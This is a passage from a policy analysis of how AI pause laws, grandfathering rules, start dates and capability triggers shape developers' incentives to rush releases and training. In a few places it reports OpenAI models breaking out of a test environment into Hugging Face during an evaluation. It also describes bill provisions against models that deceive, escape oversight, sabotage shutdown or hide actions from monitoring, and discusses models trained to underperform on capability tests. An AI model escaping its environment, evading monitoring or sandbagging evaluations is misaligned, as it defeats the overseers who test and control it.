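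Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that any talks are also complicated because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. This seems to imply that a larger American lead would help, whereas LawAI worries about the effect of making the lead permanent. Both could be right, since a country has little reason to accept second place if it thinks it can win or if the deal is no better for it than losing.

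### Whether talks would start a sprint

If serious negotiations began, how much a country could gain by rushing to build up would depend on how the deal set its limits. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power for training and China has 20. If the deal held each country to what it had on the starting date, both would have a reason to add as much as possible beforehand, because every extra unit would become a lasting advantage. If the deal instead capped both countries at 80 units, the United States would have no reason to add more, though China would still want to reach 80.

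Developers in both countries have little computing power to spare for a rush before the stop date. A few months' notice would be enough to hurry work that was nearly ready, as it was in 1958, but not to build a new data centre.

Governments can also prepare for talks in ways that don't involve training models. The United States has a reason to tighten chip controls before the talks so that it has more to offer, and China has a reason to stockpile chips before the controls tighten. Planned talks could therefore make both sides more suspicious even if no developer trained a model faster.

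### Checking each other, and slowing in steps

Verification can reduce the fear that a rival will cheat, but only for activities that outsiders can see. An agreement that covered only releases might therefore have the same weakness as the 1963 treaty. Developers would stop releasing models but continue to train and use them in private.

To check whether training had stopped, inspectors could count the chips in large data centres, measure the centres' electricity use, and examine records of what the chips had been running. Counting chips would be easier than proving what they were doing, because the same machines can train models, serve customers and generate training data. Inspectors would also need to find any data centres that a country hadn't declared. Setting up these inspections would take time, and an agreement that waited for them would give both sides longer to rush.

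Rivals could instead start with small, matching steps. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that companies agree on a minimum gap between frontier releases. They would first delay their next models by two weeks, then lengthen the gap by another two weeks after each release until it reached an agreed maximum, such as 24 weeks. If one company broke the agreement, the others could speed up again. A company that now releases every six weeks would release four models in the first 44 weeks instead of seven.

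The post compares this to the treaties that reduced American and Russian nuclear forces in stages. New START, for example, gave both countries seven years to meet its limits, so neither had to disarm first and hope the other would follow.

Small steps also reduce the reward for rushing. In the earlier example of a possible 180-day pause, a company would rush any model due in the first 46 days. If the first step were only a two-week delay, it would rush only models due in the first 13 days. The 13-day figure slightly understates the reward, because the gap grows after each release. A company that released an extra model before the start would face a gap two weeks shorter at every later step until it reached the maximum. The agreement could remove this advantage by lengthening the gaps on fixed dates rather than after each release.

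According to the post, Chinese companies might accept because they would lose little and could catch up. But if everyone waits the same number of weeks, a company six months behind will still be six months behind. It gains ground only if its models fall below the threshold, so that it can release them without delay while the leaders wait.

Companies would also argue over what counts as a frontier release. They could describe a new model as a minor update, or show it only to selected customers.

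The right to speed up again might discourage cheating, but only if companies stay ready to use it. They would have to keep finished models and computing power in reserve, and rivals might see those reserves as preparation for breaking the agreement. The Soviet Union's quick return to testing in 1961 shows why rivals would worry. A country or company outside the agreement could also disrupt it. France carried out its first nuclear test in February 1960, during the moratorium, and the Soviet Union later cited French testing as one of its reasons to resume.

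## Which models a rule covers on its first day

Lawmakers have to specify in the text of a law what happens to the models developers already have, whereas companies or countries negotiating a stop can settle this between themselves. The lawmakers' choice largely determines e, the share of the rule's burden that a developer escapes by releasing early.

### One model under four rules

Suppose a law takes effect on 1 July and costs a developer $20 million for every month that it sells a frontier model, mostly for audits and monitoring. The developer finished training its new model on 1 June and plans to test it until 15 July, then sell it until the end of the following year. Complying with the law over that period would cost $350 million. The developer could instead cut the tests short and release the model on 30 June. Under the cost formula in the earlier example, releasing it early would cost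 $98 million.

| Treatment of a model released on 30 June | What the law then costs | Share escaped (e) | Share escaped if a newer model replaces it by the end of March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| One-year grace period | $120 million | 0.66 | 1 |
| Same duties as for new models | $360 million | Slightly below 0 | Slightly below 0 |
| Duties on the company, whatever its models' dates | $360 million, the same as with a July release | 0 | 0 |

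If the law fully exempts models released before it takes effect, or gives them a one-year grace period, the developer saves much more than $98 million by releasing early, so it rushes. If the same duties apply to every model, or to the company itself, an early release saves nothing and the developer might as well finish its tests.

The last column shows that a grace period saves the developer of a short-lived model as much as a full exemption would. The lead among frontier models has changed about every seven weeks since early 2024, so a year is a long grace period, and the EU's transition lasts two years. A two-month grace period would save the developer only $30 million, too little to justify rushing the release.

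Equal treatment is harder to achieve when a law requires approval before release, because a model already on sale has missed that step. Legislators can take it off the market until the regulator approves it, or leave it on sale during the review. If the review takes 90 days and each day off the market costs $20 million, a developer that keeps selling during the review avoids losing $1.8 billion. That gives developers a strong reason to release a model before the law takes effect, even if it may eventually have to meet the same standard as every other model.

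Once people have downloaded an openly released model, its developer can't recall the copies, so others can keep running it whatever duties the law puts on the developer in July.

### What the pause bill would do to a model already on sale

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop developers from deploying unreleased systems during the pause, but The Standard's account of it mentions no order to withdraw existing ones. Casar has promised, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. So a developer could probably keep selling a model it released the day before enactment, while a developer with an equally good model still in testing would have to wait.

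In the earlier example of a 180-day pause, that difference was worth $3.6 billion. The bill would reduce that amount by banning modification and fine-tuning. The developer couldn't retrain the model to resist a newly discovered trick for extracting dangerous advice, teach it about recent events, or correct the way it uses tools. If these problems gradually cut the model's profit from $20 million a day to $10 million over the pause, the model would earn $2.7 billion and e would fall from 1 to 0.75. With a 30 per cent chance of the pause, the developer would still rush any model due in the first 40 days, compared with 46 if it could update the model freely.

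So the ban on modification wouldn't discourage rushing much, and it could make the results worse. A model released in a hurry with half its tests undone is more likely than most to need repairs, and the developer would have to either leave a fault in place or withdraw the model.

A developer might be able to fix some faults without changing the model, for instance by adding a filter that blocks certain answers. Whether this would be legal depends on what the bill means by modifying a "system". If the word includes the software around the model, adding a safety filter could be an offence. If it means only the trained model, the developer could keep improving its product throughout the pause by giving the model better tools or more time to think.

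Tom's Guide reports that the new department could order dangerous systems modified, disconnected from the internet or disabled. But the pause would start before the department had its staff, so in the first weeks there might be nobody to order a fix. The sponsors could solve this by permitting safety fixes from the first day and letting an existing agency check them.

Legislators would then have to separate a fix from an improvement. The Great American AI Act draft would define the term "material modification", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office. Wherever legislators draw that line, developers will have a reason to describe improvements as fixes, just as owners of old power plants had a reason to call major work routine maintenance.

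How the law defines "unreleased" matters just as much. An earlier Senate bill on AI evaluation, S. 2938, counts selling a system or providing access to it as deployment, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Under a definition that broad, a developer might give three customers access just before the pause, then argue that it had already deployed the model and could sell it to everyone else. This would be far cheaper than a full launch. Requiring a model to have been on general sale for, say, 90 days before it counted as released would prevent this.

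Some of the advantage could outlast the pause. The *Los Angeles Times* and *Roll Call* both report that a developer would need federal approval before deploying a model, so a model already on the market might never need it unless the developer changed it. The company would find it harder to avoid regulation. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a federal charter after the pause, and Scripps News adds that it would have to give regulators full access to its systems, staff and facilities.

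A very capable model released early to avoid the pause might still fall under the bill's permanent bans. These cover models that deceive people or try to escape human oversight, and OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment two months before the sponsors introduced the bill. The sponsors' earlier summary also counts as superintelligence any system that "can easily be modified" to match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

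### A California law that reaches back

California's training-data law, AB 2013, gives developers almost no reason to release a model early. The governor signed it in September 2024 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, but it covers generative AI systems released or substantially modified since 1 January 2022. A company that released a model in December 2025 therefore has the same duties as one that waited until January. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so the law covers practically every commercial chatbot.

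California's training data law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data on 12 topics, including who owns the data, whether it contains personal information, and when they first used it. They don't have to reveal the model or the full contents of the datasets. The law also applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune models, according to Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026), in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*.

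A law can fairly easily cover existing models if it only requires companies to disclose what they did. A developer that kept good records can describe its 2023 training data in 2026. But it can't go back and run a safety test that it should have run before training began, so covering existing models would work much better for a reporting law than for a pause.

xAI sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013. The company argued that the law violated its freedom of speech under the First Amendment and, by exposing trade secrets, took its property without compensation. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* draws attention to the law's retroactive reach as part of the property claim, since developers who built their systems years ago had no warning that they would have to disclose anything about them.

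In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he concluded that the law probably didn't violate the First Amendment, because the summaries can help customers choose between models. On trade secrets, he found that xAI had spoken about the industry in general without showing what was special about its own data. Mondaq notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty, which makes xAI's complaint less convincing. But the judge decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, so xAI could still win at trial.

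xAI appealed. In July the state told the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that the law served an important public interest in transparency (Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, covered the filing). Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the required summary to a list of ingredients on food. The court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

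If xAI wins on free speech grounds, the ruling would threaten disclosure laws elsewhere, whether or not they cover old models. A ruling based on the lack of warning would mainly threaten laws that do cover old models.

AB 2013 has been a weak test of this design because it has no enforcement provision of its own. The attorney general would have to sue under California's general unfair competition law, so a company that dislikes the duty can do the minimum and wait to see whether anyone objects.

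### Duties on companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a frontier AI law should apply to large developers rather than particular models. The law might cover a company once its annual spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American companies are building frontier systems, and point out that governments already regulate banks and insurers as companies because their products change too quickly to regulate one by one.

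Much of their argument is about the weaknesses of training compute as a way to decide which models a law covers. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 improved on earlier models largely because it thought longer before answering. Its smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly used fewer than the 10^26 operations that SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, set as its threshold. A law based on training compute could therefore miss a capable model, and as computing gets cheaper it could also cover many ordinary ones.

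Compute is also hard to count. A legislature would have to decide whether to include the compute used to generate training data, or the compute lost when a run failed and engineers restarted it from a saved copy. Counting would be even harder for a model that kept learning while customers used it. Two states could count the same model's compute differently, and a developer whose model was near the threshold would prefer the count that kept it below.

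The main advantage of a spending threshold as a deadline approaches is that a company can't change whether it's covered by releasing a model early. If OpenAI is over the threshold on 1 July, its duties apply to everything it does from then on, including work on models that it released in June or hasn't released at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan also want regulation to cover dangers that depend little on the features of any one model, such as employees sabotaging safety systems or the careless handling of secret research.

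A trigger based on spending also has weaknesses. A small company with a good enough method might build something dangerous for less than any sensible threshold. A carmaker could spend billions on AI without ever training a frontier model. Large developers could also divide research among subsidiaries or have a partner pay for it, although a statute can add this spending together. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for particular models and uses should have some role, so a legislature could keep a separate rule for dangerous models from small companies.

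If coverage depends on the previous year's spending, a company close to the threshold could also respond to the date by holding down its research budget before the law starts. This anticipation effect would be the opposite of a rush, but it probably wouldn't affect the leading developers, which spend far too much to get below any likely threshold.

Even a pause that regulates companies needs rules about their models. After deciding that OpenAI is covered, legislators still have to say which training runs it must stop and which products it may keep selling. If they let it keep selling whatever it had released by 1 July, it would have a reason to rush releases in June. Regulating the company removes that incentive only if its duties don't depend on release dates.

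### Models that developers use but don't release

A rule that restricts only release lets a developer keep training models and using them internally. S. 2938 would fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying a system without taking part in a federal evaluation programme. But the kinds of deployment LegisLetter lists don't obviously include a company's own engineers using a model to write code.

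A ban on releases could then have little effect on how quickly AI advances. Developers would lose sales, and so some of their research funding, but they could still use each new model to help build the next one. When the ban ended, the public might get a model two generations ahead of the last one released.

A rule that restricts only release would cause a rush to release but not to train, because training could continue after the rule took effect. The pause bill also stops training, so it could cause a rush to do both. A developer that finished training a model in time but hadn't released it might still be able to use it for research during the pause.

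The bill's ban on recursive self-improvement would cover the most important internal use, but it would be much harder to enforce than a ban on sales, because an inspector reading code can't easily tell whether an engineer or a forbidden model wrote it. The sponsors also want the department to monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", according to the release that Orlando Advocate reprinted. That should include models in private use, but only after the department has the staff to monitor them.

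Legislators could define deployment to include use by a developer's own employees, with an exception for safety testing. The developer would then gain much less by finishing a training run just before the pause. But testing and research overlap, so a company allowed to run a model only for testing would probably count much of its research as testing.

### Reasons to spare some existing models

The strongest argument for grandfathering is that customers already depend on existing models. A hospital that has spent six months checking its medical-records software with one model can't switch to another overnight. If the law took the old model off the market on 1 July, the hospital might lose a tool that had caused no problems, and its patients wouldn't be any safer.

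Fairness is another reason. A developer that released a model two years ago and followed every rule at the time could not have prepared for duties nobody had proposed. The argument is much weaker for a company that read the bill in April and launched in June to avoid it. A single cut-off date of 1 July protects both companies equally.

Exemptions also make laws easier to pass. Casar's promise about ChatGPT is an example, since a pause that switched off a product people use every day would quickly lose public support. Developers may also fight a bill less if it leaves their current sales alone. But an exemption can favour established companies over new ones that have to meet every duty from their first release, so a large developer's support for it doesn't necessarily mean the law is well designed.

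Legislators can protect customers with little benefit to developers who rush by letting people keep using a model if they were already using it 90 days before the law took effect, while applying the full duties to new sales. A two-year-old model would have many such customers, and a model released the day before the law took effect would have none. Without the 90-day requirement, a company with hundreds of millions of users could move them all to its new model the night before and call them existing customers.

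Another way is to exempt old models only from duties that can't sensibly be applied to them. A developer can't redo the planning of a finished model, but it can monitor the model, report accidents and give auditors access. With the figures in the first example, applying these duties from 1 July would remove the reward for an early release, and the model could stay available.

### How far back a US law can reach

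The US Constitution forbids Congress and the states from passing ex post facto laws, which punish people for acts that weren't crimes when they did them. If the pause bill became law in July, a court couldn't send anyone to prison under it for releasing a model in June. Congress could still make it a crime to keep selling the model afterwards. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court let Georgia seize liquor that a man had bought legally before the state banned possession, because the offence was keeping it after the ban. This leaves a gap for open models, since the developer may do nothing further after posting the files.

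Civil duties can reach further back. The Fifth Amendment protects people from losing property without due process of law, but courts usually accept a retroactive economic law if the legislature had a rational purpose. In 1976 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to make coal companies compensate miners with black lung disease who had already left the industry. The limits are hard to state exactly. In 1998 the Court blocked a law that charged a company for the health care of miners it had employed decades earlier, but the justices in the majority didn't agree on a single reason.

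*Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) governs when a federal statute is unclear about whether it applies to past conduct. While Barbara Landgraf's appeal in a workplace sexual harassment suit was pending, Congress passed a law allowing damages in such cases. The Supreme Court refused to apply it to hers. Unless Congress clearly says otherwise, courts presume that a new statute doesn't take away rights people had when they acted, increase their liability for past conduct, or attach new duties to completed transactions.

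A law can upset someone's plans without being retroactive in this sense. The Court's example was a gambling ban that hurts a person who has already started building a casino. By the same reasoning, a law that requires audits for every frontier model on sale after 1 July regulates future sales, even if the developer released the model in June and expected to avoid the audits. A civil fine for the unaudited June release would be retroactive, and Congress would have to say plainly that it intended to impose one.

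If a pause bill said only that developers must test "advanced AI systems before deployment", courts would have to decide how it treats existing models, and the presumption against retroactivity would favour a developer that had rushed to release. AB 2013 avoids this uncertainty by stating its 2022 date in the text. A federal equivalent would need a similar sentence, and would be safer from legal challenge if it required developers to do something new with their old models rather than penalising them for what they had failed to do earlier.

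A clearly worded law can still face a claim for compensation like xAI's. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, but that Monsanto had no claim over pesticide data it gave the government after the law had warned that officials might disclose it. Early notice therefore helps a disclosure law survive a legal challenge. It also gives developers more time to act before the law takes effect, which is a problem only if the law rewards them for doing so.

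## How soon a rule starts, and what triggers it

Applying the same duties to old and new models removes the reward for releasing a model early, but it can't undo a finished training run. A law that stops training will therefore give developers some reason to train before it takes effect. How much training they can do depends on how long they have, and on whether the law takes effect on a set date or when a specified event occurs.

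### Pausing now or later

Many people who would support an eventual pause don't want one yet. They argue that today's models aren't dangerous enough to justify it, and that a later pause would give safety researchers more capable models to work with. Some also think the public will accept only a few months of pause, so a government shouldn't use them up early. If nothing went wrong during an early pause, voters might not support another.

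People who want an immediate pause reply that a promise to pause later would give companies a reason to borrow money, hire staff and buy chips as fast as they could. They also doubt that anyone could choose the right moment, since models would keep improving while governments arranged the pause. And they expect a first pause to make a second one easier, because it would prove that governments can stop development. *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, by the campaign group PauseAI, argues that the more people invest in future AI, the more money will go into lobbying against a pause. The group follows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice to act as if an uncertain deadline will come as early as possible.

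No pause can start instantly. Companies need time to shut down their training runs, and governments need longer to check that they have. If companies promise to stop "as soon as possible," outsiders can't tell whether one that takes three weeks needs the time or is stalling. With a two-week deadline, any company still training on the fifteenth day has broken its promise. A company could also announce that it will stop on a named date if its main rival does, which gives the rival a specific offer to accept or refuse.

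The warning about expansion applies mainly to rules with distant or vague start dates. With two weeks' notice, a developer could release a finished model but couldn't raise money and build a data centre.

The claim that one pause makes the next easier is harder to judge. Governments learned a lot about managing epidemics from Covid restrictions, but the restrictions also left many people unwilling to accept such measures again. A government could train inspectors and test its methods without ordering a pause.

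AI Futures Project is confident that the United States should slow development sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some members think slowing today would clearly help, while others expect little or no benefit. The group warns that if the country waits, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees it has reached this one. But slowing early could use up some of the American lead over China. *We're Not Ready*, an older essay on pausing, objected that a campaign for an immediate pause might win only a "partial pause" that applied in some countries and not others.

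### A start on enactment

The simplest way to give developers less time to rush is to make a law bind on the day the president signs it, as the sponsors of the pause bill intend. Congress can act very quickly in an emergency. It received and passed the Emergency Banking Act on 9 March 1933, and President Roosevelt signed it that evening. The act confirmed the nationwide bank closure he had ordered three days earlier. Depositors had no time to react to the act itself, but they had already spent weeks withdrawing money because they expected banks to close. After Michigan's governor shut his state's banks on 14 February, people elsewhere withdrew their money in case their state was next.

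An AI pause would probably spend much longer in Congress, which would give developers time to release models they had already trained.

An immediate start also requires a rule that companies can follow without further guidance. They could roughly understand an order to stop training runs above 10^25 operations, but not an order to have an adequate safety plan until someone defined "adequate". Moving quickly can also leave legislators with little idea of what they are passing, as in 1933, when House members voted on the Emergency Banking Act after about 40 minutes of debate and without printed copies.

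### A standstill while officials write the rules

Writing detailed rules can take longer than passing the law. If Congress passed a law in January and the regulator took 18 months to write the detailed rules, developers could train under the old rules until July of the following year. A standstill prevents this by freezing things as they are until the new rules are ready.

Local governments often do this with land. In 1981 the agency that regulates building around Lake Tahoe imposed a moratorium while it wrote a new plan to protect the lake. In 1983 it stopped reviewing projects altogether until it adopted the plan the next year, according to the lawyers Kindermann and Yamachika. Landowners sued for compensation, but in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) the Supreme Court held that the agency didn't have to pay them for the 32 months of delay. The Environmental Law Institute's *Supreme Court Bolsters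 Land-Use Planning in Historic Property Rights Case* (2002) called the ruling a major blow to property-rights advocates.

The Court warned that if governments had to compensate owners for every moratorium, they might rush their planning or stop using moratoria, which would give owners a reason to build quickly before a plan could stop them. But it also suggested that judges might be more sceptical of a moratorium lasting more than a year.

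The dissenting justices counted the delay as nearly six years, as California Planning & Development Report noted. They included the period after the agency adopted its plan in 1984, when California sued because it thought the plan was too weak and a federal court blocked it. A standstill can last far longer than intended if someone challenges the rules meant to end it. Companies that found AI rules too strict would probably challenge them, and so would campaigners who found them too weak.

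The pause bill is a standstill of this kind with no fixed end. California gives cities much less freedom to impose one. Curtin (2002), in *'Tahoe-Sierra' Will Encourage Use of State's Moratorium Law*, describes the state's procedure for interim urgency ordinances, which lets a city council block projects immediately for 45 days with a four-fifths vote and without the usual notice. After public hearings, the council can extend the block to a total of two years.

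Congress could similarly make an AI pause short at first and require a vote to renew it. But a fixed end date would give developers a reason to delay the rule-writing, in the hope that the pause would expire first. Under an open-ended pause, they would want the regulator to finish quickly, because they couldn't resume training until it did.

AI development is also easier to move than home construction. A landowner at Lake Tahoe couldn't build a house elsewhere and bring it back after the moratorium, but a developer could train a model abroad unless the law also covered its foreign operations.

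### A start date set back to the announcement

Tax authorities have a similar problem whenever they announce a change in advance. In April 2009 the British government said it would cut tax relief on pension contributions for people with incomes of £150,000 or more, starting in April 2011. High earners would have had two years to put extra money into their pensions on the old terms, so the government introduced a special charge that applied from the day of the announcement. People could keep making their regular contributions, but those who paid in much more than usual generally lost the extra relief.

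British officials call such measures anti-forestalling rules. When the government announced on 29 July 2024 that private school fees would carry value added tax from January 2025, it also applied the tax to fees for those later terms that parents paid on or after the day of the announcement. Backdating a rule to its announcement doesn't stop people from acting earlier if they expect the rule. The Labour Party had promised the tax long before it won power, so some parents had already paid years in advance.

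An AI law could use the same method by treating every model released after the bill's introduction as a new model. Suppose a senator introduces a bill on 1 March and it takes effect on 1 July. A developer that rushed out a model in June could sell it for only a few weeks before having to withdraw it until the regulator approved it, so e, the share of the burden that an early release escapes, would be close to zero. Models released before 1 March could stay on the market.

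Some companies that weren't rushing would suffer too. A developer that had always planned to release a model in April would have to withdraw it in July. The British pension rule avoided most of this problem by protecting regular contributions, but frontier releases don't follow a regular schedule.

Members of Congress also introduce thousands of bills that never pass. If any bill could, once enacted, apply retroactively from the day it was introduced, customers might hesitate to rely on a new model whenever a strict bill was pending. The day one chamber passes the bill would be a better starting point, because far fewer bills get that far and those that do have real support. Similarly, US tax law lets the Treasury apply a regulation from the day it publishes a notice describing what the regulation will contain.

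### Standing emergency powers

Congress can also pass a law in advance that gives officials a power to use as soon as it is needed. The Federal Aviation Administration already had the power to ground aircraft when a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. It grounded the model three days later and kept it out of service for 20 months.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would create a similar power over AI. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at cloud prices, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take proportionate action, such as suspending accounts or shutting the system down.

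An appeal wouldn't delay the order. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and no reply within five days would count as a refusal. It could also go to a federal appeals court. The fine for disobeying could be up to $20 million a day, the same amount the developer in the earlier example lost for each day off the market. A larger company might prefer to pay the fine, though the government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

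Developers couldn't avoid an order under this bill by releasing a model before a particular day, because an order would depend on an incident. A poorly tested model is also more likely to cause one. But a company would have a reason to argue that an incident didn't count. The bill covers models that sabotage a shutdown or hide their actions from monitoring, as well as unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. None of this counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws.

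According to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), lawmakers cited the Hugging Face break-in in support of the bill. Yet OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, so a company in OpenAI's position could argue that the bill didn't apply. The government could answer that the evaluation stopped being a structured test when the models attacked a real company.

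The Secretary could act only after an incident had occurred, so an alarming test result wouldn't be enough. TechRepublic also raised the concern that businesses could suddenly lose systems they depend on. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, a supporter of the bill, said developers who can monitor and shut down their AI agents "will ship faster" and win customers that their competitors can't. If he is right, the law would speed up releases by making the products more trustworthy rather than by giving companies a deadline to beat.

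### Capability triggers and how companies could game them

Working faster doesn't help a developer escape a capability trigger, such as the failed test in Alaga and Schuett's pausing plan, because it makes the duty apply sooner. But the developer can stop just short of the trigger. France has a similar pattern with its labour law, which imposes many extra duties on companies with at least 50 employees. Far more French companies have 49 employees than 50.

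Developers could respond the same way to a threshold based on training compute. S. 2938, the Senate bill on AI evaluation, would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to CongressDocket. A developer could stop at 9.9 × 10^25 and spend the money it saved on better data or on running the finished model for longer on each query. The bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose another definition, but Congress would have to approve it, and approval could take longer than finding a workaround.

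PauseAI tries to close this gap by covering any general-purpose model that has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), is trained with more than 10^25 operations, or is expected to be more capable than GPT-4. The last condition would catch small but powerful models. But as PauseAI acknowledges, it is hard to predict a model's capabilities before training it, so a regulator couldn't always tell which training runs to stop. GPT-4 is also so far behind current models that this condition would cover almost every important new commercial model.

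If a duty depends on test results, a company might train its model to do badly on the test. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could probably detect deliberate underperformance. Inspectors could train the model further on the test's tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities, and use AI auditors to search the company's research for signs of cheating.

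The incentives also depend on whether one company's model can trigger a pause for everyone. Suppose all companies must stop once any model scores 100 on a test, and the best score is 94 and rising by a point a month. Everyone can expect a pause in about six months, so the trigger works much like a fixed date. Companies behind the leader have a reason to rush out whatever they can before the pause. The leader may try to keep its score at 99, or at least keep the next result secret. If each company's duty depended only on its own models, the companies further behind wouldn't face this deadline.

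### Limits that tighten in steps

Some laws start with a mild limit and tighten it on a published schedule. The US Environmental Protection Agency cut the lead allowed in a gallon of leaded petrol from 1.1 grams to 0.5 in July 1985, and to 0.1 in January 1986. Refiners that went below the limit in 1985 could save the difference as credits and use them until the end of 1987. The credits rewarded early cuts, so the expected rule made refiners reduce lead sooner, as the government wanted.

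AI companies could earn similar credits by using less computing power for research than the law allowed. But a gram of lead did about the same harm in 1987 as in 1985, while research postponed for two years would use better chips and models. The credits would therefore have to lose value over time, or companies could save them for a later, more dangerous burst of progress.

Phasing in a law over several steps also makes each rush smaller. Suppose a law splits the burden of the 180-day pause in the earlier example into four equal steps, several months apart, and an early release escapes only the next step. At each step, the developer would rush only models due in the next 23 days, compared with 46 days if the whole burden started at once. If releases are evenly spread, the four small rushes bring forward as much work in total as the single large one, but no model is rushed by more than 23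 days. If rearranging a launch also had a fixed cost of $200 million, each of the four windows would shrink to 12 days, and the total work brought forward would be less than a third of what it would be with a single start.

Some limits are based on each company's or country's past activity. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the gases that were damaging the ozone layer relative to output and use in 1986, which nobody could change by the time they signed. In 2007, its members agreed to freeze developing countries' production and use of a group of replacement gases from 2013, at the average level for 2009 and 2010. Those years were still to come, so a country that produced more in them could keep producing more afterwards. Demand for air conditioners and refrigerators was growing quickly anyway, so it is hard to say how much the baseline added to production.

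An AI law could easily make the same mistake by basing a cap on what companies do after the law is proposed. Suppose a company has a million chips and uses half of them for research, and a law due on 1 July will cap its research at whatever it used in June. If the company moves 200,000 chips from serving customers to research in June, it permanently raises its limit from 500,000 to 700,000. Moving the chips would not raise a cap based on the months before anyone proposed the law. When President Nixon froze wages and prices on 15 August 1971, he used the previous 30 days as the baseline, and the freeze began the same evening. He could act that quickly because Congress had given him the power a year earlier.

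### Minimum shares of computing power

AI Futures Project proposes limits that don't depend on past use. Each frontier company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its computing power to run models for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5 per cent for making its models more capable. If the government raised the customers' share to 100 per cent, the rule would amount to a pause. The group suggests doing this until better rules are ready.

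The duty to publish addresses an enforcement problem. Auditors would struggle to separate safety research from research that makes models more capable, because a lot of research does both. But a company that used its safety share to improve its models would have to give its competitors the results it had paid for.

Publication could also make the safety research less useful, since a company might leave its best secret methods out of experiments to avoid revealing them. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 per cent, small enough to do little damage even if companies misused all of it. The government would adjust the disclosure rules until they worked and then raise the share to about 25 per cent. Auditors inside the companies would check chip use.

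Limiting capability research to a percentage of a company's chips gives the company little reason to expand before the law starts. A company with a million chips could use 50,000 for capability research. To use 100,000, it would need another million chips and enough new customers to keep 700,000 of them busy.

The last few weeks before the rule starts would still be valuable. Suppose the company normally uses half its computing power for capability research and must cut this to 5 per cent on 1 July. If it moves another quarter of its chips from customers to research in June, it gains as much research computing as the law would allow in the following 150 days. It will have to use most of its chips for customers from July, so it may be willing to give customers slower service in June. Legislators could discourage this by measuring research's share of computing over a whole year that began before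 the announcement. Chips used for research in June would then reduce what the company could use later.

As an alternative, the group suggests a rule that would let companies use a model for AI research only once at least nine months had passed since it finished training. Customers would usually get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it for this work. The group's modelling suggests that, compared with minimum shares, this rule would allow faster progress at lower capability levels and slow it more at higher levels, where the group thinks speed is more dangerous.

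A company that finished training a model the day before the rule began would still have to wait nine months to use it for research. But when the rule began, the company's researchers would lose access to every model finished in the previous nine months, so they would have a reason to use those models as much as possible beforehand. The company could also start the nine months sooner by declaring a model finished early and describing later training as minor updates.

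The group would ideally limit risk directly. For example, it suggests that a company might have to keep the chance of a catastrophe, such as an irreversible AI takeover, below about 1 per cent a month, as estimated by outside assessors. A rushed training run would count against the company whenever it took place. But the assessors would have to make difficult judgements under pressure from the companies, and a government could use their estimates to punish a company it disliked.

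### The cost of haste

AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order companies to slow down now with very little preparation. This is more plausible for a complete halt than for a rule that relies on tests, definitions and trained staff. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, analyses a rule-based framework that OpenAI proposed in June. Many of its main requirements depend on things that don't exist yet, including an agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement and a pool of qualified auditors. OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress overrode the state laws before the federal requirements were ready, the state rules could disappear years before the federal ones worked. Developers would then have a long lead time with fewer duties than they have now.

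Agencies can take years just to define what a rule covers. Congress passed a law in 2022 that requires companies to report serious cyber incidents, but Khan points out that four years later the cybersecurity agency implementing it still hadn't settled which incidents count. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the same agency 90 days to write the first rules under that act.

Federal agencies normally have to publish a draft rule, consider comments on it, and wait at least 30 days before the final version takes effect, which gives developers clear warning. But an agency that skips this process or stretches its powers may lose in court. In November 2021 the federal workplace safety agency used an emergency procedure to require large employers to have their workers vaccinated against Covid or regularly tested. Two months later the Supreme Court blocked the rule because Congress hadn't given the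 agency such broad power over public health. If a court blocked an AI pause in the same way, developers would know that the government wanted to stop them, but they would be free to continue until it tried again.

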